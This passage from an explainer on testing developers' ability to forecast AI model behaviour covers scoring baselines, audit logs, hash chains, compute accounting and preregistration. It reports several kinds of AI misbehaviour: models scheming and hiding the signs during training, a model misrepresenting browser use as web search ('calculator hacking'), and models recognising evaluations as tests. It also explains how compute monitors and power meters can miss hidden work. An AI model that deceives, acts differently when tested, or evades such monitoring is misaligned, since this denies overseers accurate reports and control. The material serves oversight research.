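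An administrator can check the limits it sets with a deliberately simple model. Suppose a team trains a small model to refuse any request that mentions a bank and confirms that it does so reliably. The team then takes a prediction test on this model under the same limits as the developer. If the descriptions don't say which requests mention a bank, the team will fail despite understanding its model almost completely, and the administrator will know that the descriptions are too vague. Chan also suggests that developers try different limits in internal tests, where little depends on the result.

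### What the comparison group reveals

Chan proposes a control group whose members know only basic facts about the target, such as its size and training compute. This group can show whether a test is too easy. Suppose half the answers are yes, so a constant forecast of 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25. The developer and the comparison group forecast the target's behaviour, and the bank team forecasts the behaviour of its simple model. The table gives four possible sets of Brier scores.

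| Comparison group | Developer | Bank team | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.05 | The test is too easy |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.24 | The limits make the test impossible |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.08 | The developer doesn't understand the target, or its behaviour is mostly chance |
| 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.08 | The developer knows something specific about the target |

The administrator needs the bank team to tell the second and third cases apart. Repeated runs of the target would then show how much of the third is due to chance.

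The comparison group can also show that only part of a test is easy. On Chen and colleagues' benchmark, knowing the frequency of each failure mode helped on the full test but not on questions about a single failure mode. A comparison group with this knowledge would look skilful overall, so the administrator should also compare scores within each failure mode.

An administrator that averages the group's forecasts should do the same for an equal number of the developer's staff, because averaging several people's forecasts improves their Brier score. If two members give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.6 to something that doesn't happen, their scores are 0.04 and 0.36, which average 0.20. Their average forecast of 0.4 scores 0.16.

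The group may also need the developer's help to get basic facts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that companies' average transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and that training compute is among the things they are most secretive about.

### If the research is public

If developers published their training data, outsiders, including members of the comparison group, could train their own proxies. Current law requires little such disclosure. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses the rules in California and the European Union, which require summaries rather than the datasets. For example, Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) mentions publicly accessible, licensed and proprietary datasets, but doesn't give enough information to train a copy.

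Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, goes much further. It is a detailed scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI development, and *AI 2040 Plan A* presents it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Chen and colleagues describe it as publishing training data but not weights. The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, however, would make code and algorithms public but keep "significant fractions of the training data", as well as the weights, inside secure data centres.

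Outsiders wouldn't need the data, however, because anyone could buy computing time inside these data centres and run experiments on checkpoints. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says this would include fine-tuning. Members of the public could use closer proxy models than they could build from published data. A comparison group would know only basic facts if its members chose not to look further.

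Such openness would also help the administrator, which could run its proxy baseline on the same checkpoints as the developer. The schedule with fresh data would still work if forecasters stayed in a closed room for those four hours, but tests that depend on older data being secret would not work. As one reader of Plan A objected, nobody can undo this kind of transparency later.

Long-lasting secrecy also causes problems. The Planned Obsolescence post is by a staff member at METR, an organisation that assesses risks from AI models. METR's staff had to justify each question to the companies in advance and couldn't ask them to describe their training in detail. One employee who tested a company's systems from the inside couldn't discuss the work with his manager for three weeks. Once METR could consult more people, they raised considerations it had missed. A prediction test needs similar restrictions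 only for an afternoon, so it doesn't justify making them permanent.

### Who should hold the access

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) proposes giving access to independent assessors instead of the public. The assessors would test checkpoints, inspect training data and review the developer's decisions during training. Apollo Research is concerned that partway through training a model might show signs of scheming (secretly pursuing its own goals) and hide them by the end.

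An assessor with this access could also run the private checkpoints that an administrator would otherwise have to leave out of its proxy baseline. In the simplest version of the proposal, the assessor sends the developer a fixed set of tests to run, which would reveal the questions. Connecting remotely to the developer's system would also reveal them, because the developer receives each prompt. The assessor should therefore wait until the developer has submitted its forecasts before running the test questions on any checkpoint.

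Apollo Research suggests starting with two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently, and sharing only the training data used between them. This would also make a good prediction test. Forecasters who hadn't worked on the run could study the earlier checkpoint and the data, then predict how the later checkpoint behaves. A developer worried about revealing secrets could use an old training run.

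Outsiders don't yet routinely get this access. MINT Research describes an investigation in which METR's researchers spent six days at OpenAI after its AI agents were involved in a hacking incident. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose during training.

The assessor shouldn't also be a forecaster, since it would have the best proxy models and might choose the questions. The roles are hard to separate later because, as Apollo Research points out, some valuable information fits into a few sentences and no technical control can make a person forget it. Someone who has inspected a developer's training run therefore can't join the comparison group for that model, even after their access ends.

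## Audit logs and declared experiments

Rules about compute and access work only if the administrator can check whether forecasters followed them. A developer can help by logging every training and testing job it runs. With a good log, the administrator could also allow small experiments instead of banning them, as long as forecasters declare each one and write down beforehand what they expect it to show.

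### What a log should record

The table shows one log entry, for a fine-tuning run on a small sibling of the target. A fingerprint here is a cryptographic hash, a kind of short code that forecasters can also use to seal their forecasts.

| Field | Example | What the administrator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Job | Fine-tune the small sibling on dataset 14 | Whether the forecaster declared it |
| Time | 3 March, 10:02:10 to 10:02:16 | Whether it came before the forecast |
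| Compute | One chip, 2.3 × 10¹⁵ operations | Whether the log adds up to the chips' total use |
| Starting weights | Fingerprint 7c1e… | Which model the run began from |
| Data | Fingerprint a94f… | Whether the forecaster used the test's dataset |
| Evaluations | 4,000 questions, fingerprint 03bd… | Whether the forecaster put the test questions to a proxy |
| Final weights | Fingerprint e210… | Whether a later job began from this model |

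*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a training ledger that has most of these fields and also lists which documents the model processed at each recorded step.

Fingerprints can show that two files are identical, but not whether a difference between them matters. A forecaster who changes one comma in a test question gets a completely new fingerprint. *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) describes a case in which two equivalent runs looked different because their fingerprints accidentally included a counter and a label that had no effect on training. The administrator therefore needs the right to see the data behind a fingerprint, at least for a random sample of entries.

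### How a hash chain exposes changes

A developer could edit an ordinary log after the test. A hash chain makes this detectable in four steps:

1. The logging software writes an entry.
2. It calculates a hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash together. (The first entry uses a fixed starting value.)
3. It stores the new hash and uses it when calculating the next one.
4. At regular intervals, it sends the latest hash to the administrator, who notes the time.

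Suppose the developer later changes entry 40 in a log of 100. When the administrator recalculates the chain, the hashes stop matching at entry 40. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small program that recalculates the chain and reports the first mismatch. The developer could hide the change by recalculating every hash from entry 40 onwards, but the last hash would then differ from the copy the administrator already holds. Without that copy, the developer could rewrite the whole log undetected.

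The technique is well established. *NovaFabric* (2026) traces it to Haber and Stornetta's work on timestamping documents and notes that Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates, uses a related structure across the internet.

That structure is a Merkle tree, which also helps a developer keep entries secret. The software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one hash remains. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) explains that anyone with an entry and a short proof can confirm that the entry belongs to the log. For a log of 1,024 entries, the proof needs ten hashes, and the administrator doesn't have to see the other 1,023 entries.

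An intact chain shows that nobody edited the log, but not that the entries were true when the developer wrote them or that the developer logged every job.

### Checking a declared run

The administrator can check for false entries by repeating part of the job. In a method called proof-of-learning, the developer saves checkpoints during training, and a verifier repeats the training between some of them to see whether the results match. But *SciCheck* (2026) cites later work showing that a dishonest developer can construct a log that passes this check using less computation than honest training requires.

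Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, added a cheaper test that is harder to fool. A language model's loss is unusually low on text that it has just trained on:

memorisation = average loss on unseen text − loss on the claimed training text

If a checkpoint has a loss of 3.2 on unseen text and 3.1 on the text that the developer says it was trained on most recently, memorisation is the difference, 0.1. It would be close to zero for a checkpoint that the developer made up. Choi and colleagues' new tests use 1% of the training data and about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The researchers also require the developer to derive the random starting weights and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset, so the developer can't choose either to support a false account of the training.

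Secret extra data is harder to find, because the verifier can't measure memorisation of text it doesn't have. In experiments with the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, adding 5% computer code to one stretch of training caused a suspicious jump in the weights, and retraining that stretch confirmed the problem. However, Choi and colleagues say their tests would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches. A forecaster who slipped a test's 150 examples into the end of a large declared run might therefore go undetected.

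*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) applies the same idea to fine-tuning. It describes a system that hashes the run's intermediate states so that an auditor can have selected steps repeated and compare the results.

### Comparing the log with total chip use

To find jobs that the developer never logged, the administrator can compare the log with everything the chips did. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, call this compute accounting. One version assumes that the declared jobs ran efficiently:

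chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. Suppose a developer runs 100 chips for a week, or 16,800 chip-hours. Each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the administrator assumes 40% utilisation. If the logged jobs add up to 2.16 × 10²² operations, they account for 15,000 chip-hours and leave 1,800 unexplained.

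In that time, the developer could have trained a billion-weight model from scratch about 21 times, or done the fine-tuning run in the table more than a million times. But the chips may have achieved 36% utilisation instead of 40%, in which case the logged jobs took the whole week and left no time for other runs. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation can range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job and the hardware.

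Measuring electricity is of limited help in detecting hidden work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) explains that the energy an operation uses depends on things the developer controls, such as the number format and the clock speed. Suppose 100 declared operations could take anywhere from 100 to 140 units of energy. A developer who does them with 100 units can use another 40 on hidden work, and the total will still be within the range expected for the declared operations alone.

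The three researchers calculated from measurements on Nvidia A100 chips that, in the worst case, a power meter can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the machine's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. With the strictest extra checks, which include repeating the declared work, it falls to 5.9%. On one A100, that would still leave room for about 700 of the small fine-tuning runs a day.

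*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes future processors that would attach a receipt to each result, recording the operations and data that produced it. An inspector could follow the receipts back to a model's random starting weights and add up the compute used.

### The smallest run that anyone can detect

Most methods for detecting hidden training are designed to catch much larger runs than a forecaster needs. An early proposal, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), suggested that chips save a fingerprint of the weights in their memory at random times, once every ten days on average. Inspectors would check a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to explain each fingerprint with a record of the training run that produced it. For a developer with 1,000 chips, 243 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run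 the size of GPT-3's, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations. Seven inspections a year would give the same chance of catching a run about 30 times larger.

A six-second fine-tuning run would have about a 1 in 144,000 chance of leaving a fingerprint, and an inspector would then have to pick the right chip. Shavit acknowledges that the system doesn't apply to small-scale training.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a power meter for a whole data centre. During a large training run, the chips alternate about once a second between calculating and exchanging results, and the method looks for this rhythm. It caught at least 96% of runs that the developer didn't try to hide. However, the simulation treats smaller training runs and fine-tuning as background, so the method isn't designed to find either.

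A sensor on every chip could detect much shorter runs. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a probe to one chip's power supply and fitted a monitor to recordings of the chip's permitted work, which was idling and running a finished model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson hid among this work, including some that lasted only 5.1 seconds.

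But when Kimpson added training to the recordings of permitted work, the monitor no longer detected hidden training. An administrator who allows declared fine-tuning would have to include it in those recordings, so the monitor might fail to detect undeclared fine-tuning. Running test questions on an existing model would be even harder to detect, because running a finished model is already permitted.

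Forecasters could also use chips that nobody monitors. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably find only sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a strict draft treaty, covers only clusters with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. A forecaster needs only one chip to fine-tune a small model, and could also rely on the remembered result of an old experiment without using a chip.

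An audit log can deter a developer from lying about large runs and help an honest one keep accurate records, but it can't prove that a forecaster ran no experiments.

### Why a ban would do harm

Because small runs are so hard to detect, a ban on experiments would mainly restrict honest forecasters. It would also interfere with ordinary language model development, where Heineman and colleagues describe small-scale experiments as ubiquitous. A developer that had to stop running them before a prediction test might miss a harmful side effect that a small run would have revealed.

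Declaring experiments also takes time, because a person has to write each hypothesis, while software can fill in most of a log automatically. To limit this work, the administrator could require hypotheses only for runs that use the test's data or questions, or that the forecaster wants to cite in support of a forecast.

### When to run the target instead

When deciding whether to release a model, running it may be better than asking anyone to forecast its behaviour from theory. Williams and colleagues start with real conversations that users had with an earlier model. They cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write the next reply. An AI grader counts how often these replies show each kind of misbehaviour, and the rates serve as forecasts of the rates after release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in OpenAI's GPT-5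 series between August 2025 and March 2026.

Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour in three of those releases, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. In 13 cases, the rate of some type of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for OpenAI's usual tests, which consist of prompts that caused trouble in the past.

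Simulated conversations are also harder for models to recognise as tests than traditional evaluations are. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of real conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of examples from each type of traditional evaluation. Its rate for simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real ones.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of this error came from differences between the simulated environment and the real product. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Rare failures are a more basic problem, since a simulation of 1 million conversations has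 only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations.

This method would break the rules of a prediction test, because the forecaster runs the target on close substitutes for the real questions. A regulator could use the method to estimate how a model will behave in ordinary conversations, and use a prediction test for situations that earlier users never created.

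### Two forecasts and a register

To permit experiments without giving full credit for copying their results, an administrator can ask for two forecasts:

1. The forecaster receives the question and submits a first forecast, with reasons, before running anything.
2. Before each experiment, the forecaster registers the model, the data, the compute, a hypothesis and the result it predicts.
3. The forecaster runs the experiments on logged chips and reports every result.
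4. The forecaster submits a second forecast and explains what changed.
5. The administrator runs the target and scores the two forecasts separately.

Suppose the administrator plans to fine-tune the target on 1,000 new answers giving careers advice. The question is whether this will raise the target's rate of agreement with users' false claims by more than five percentage points. Similar datasets have done so in a quarter of past cases.

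The forecaster reads the data and notices that 300 answers begin by praising the user. They suspect that the praise trains the model to agree, and submit a first forecast of 0.40. They then register two runs on a small model related to the target, one with the full dataset and one without the praise.

| Run on the small sibling | Predicted rise | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 6 points | 8 points |
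| Praise removed | 1 point | 7 points |
| 50 answers replaced with ones that correct the user | 2 points | 2 points |

Removing the praise makes almost no difference, so the theory is wrong. The forecaster goes back to the data instead of copying the sibling and predicting a rise, and finds that none of the answers corrects a user's mistake. They register the run in the last row to test whether the lack of corrections explains the sibling's rise, and the result supports this. The target's earlier training contained as few corrections as the sibling's, so the forecaster submits a second forecast of 0.85.

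After fine-tuning, the target agrees with false claims nine points more often, so the answer is yes. The baseline for the first forecast is the base rate, and the baseline for the second is 0.60, which is how often the target also showed a rise in past tests when the sibling did.

| | Forecast | Squared gap | Baseline | Baseline's squared gap | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before experiments | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
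| After experiments | 0.85 | 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

(The last column subtracts one squared gap from the other, which avoids the incentive to misreport that comes with dividing them, as in the skill score.)

The experiments made the forecast far more accurate, but they would have helped a copier even more. The forecaster's lead over the baseline therefore shrank from 0.20 to 0.14. The result on a single question could be due to luck, so a real test would need dozens of questions.

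The register also helps with the hard case where a forecaster's small model contradicts their theory. Here the administrator can see that the forecaster proposed a new theory and tested it before changing the forecast. If the forecaster had raised the forecast to 0.85 straight after the failed run, with no new reason, the administrator could have treated the second forecast as proxy simulation.

### What registration can and can't prevent

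Other sciences already use registers. Leading medical journals began to require advance registration of clinical trials in 2005, and many psychologists started to preregister their studies in the 2010s, after well-known findings failed to replicate. Registration makes it harder to present an after-the-fact explanation as a prediction, or to hide a trial that found nothing. But some researchers still report a different outcome from the one they registered, and readers find out only if somebody checks the paper against the registration.

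In OpenAI's deployment study, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. One hypothesis was that the simulation would beat forecasts based on OpenAI's usual tests. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of a result at least this favourable was 13% for the March forecasts and 0.6% for the April ones. The team then found a mistake in its calculation for the usual tests, and correcting it raised the April figure to 4.7%. They report all three figures and say the last one shouldn't count as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

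Small training runs are harder to police than clinical trials. A trial can take years and involve hundreds of patients, so it is hard to run one secretly and register it afterwards. But a forecaster can fine-tune a small model in seconds, look at the result and then register the result as a hypothesis. To prevent this, the administrator can write a new dataset and collect the first forecast and the first hypotheses in a closed room. For later experiments, the administrator can supply the chips, which gives it a complete log of what runs on those chips but not on any others.

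Forecasters might also register many hypotheses and hope that one fits. If each of ten independent hypotheses has a 20% chance of fitting by luck, there is an 89% chance that at least one will. The administrator should therefore count all of them, including those the forecaster stops mentioning. It should also require numerical predictions, since almost any result would fit a hypothesis such as "the data may affect the model's tone".

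A secret run between the two forecasts can still raise the second score, because the baseline includes only the proxies the administrator knows about. The closed room protects the first score from this, so an administrator that doubts a developer's honesty should give the first score more weight.
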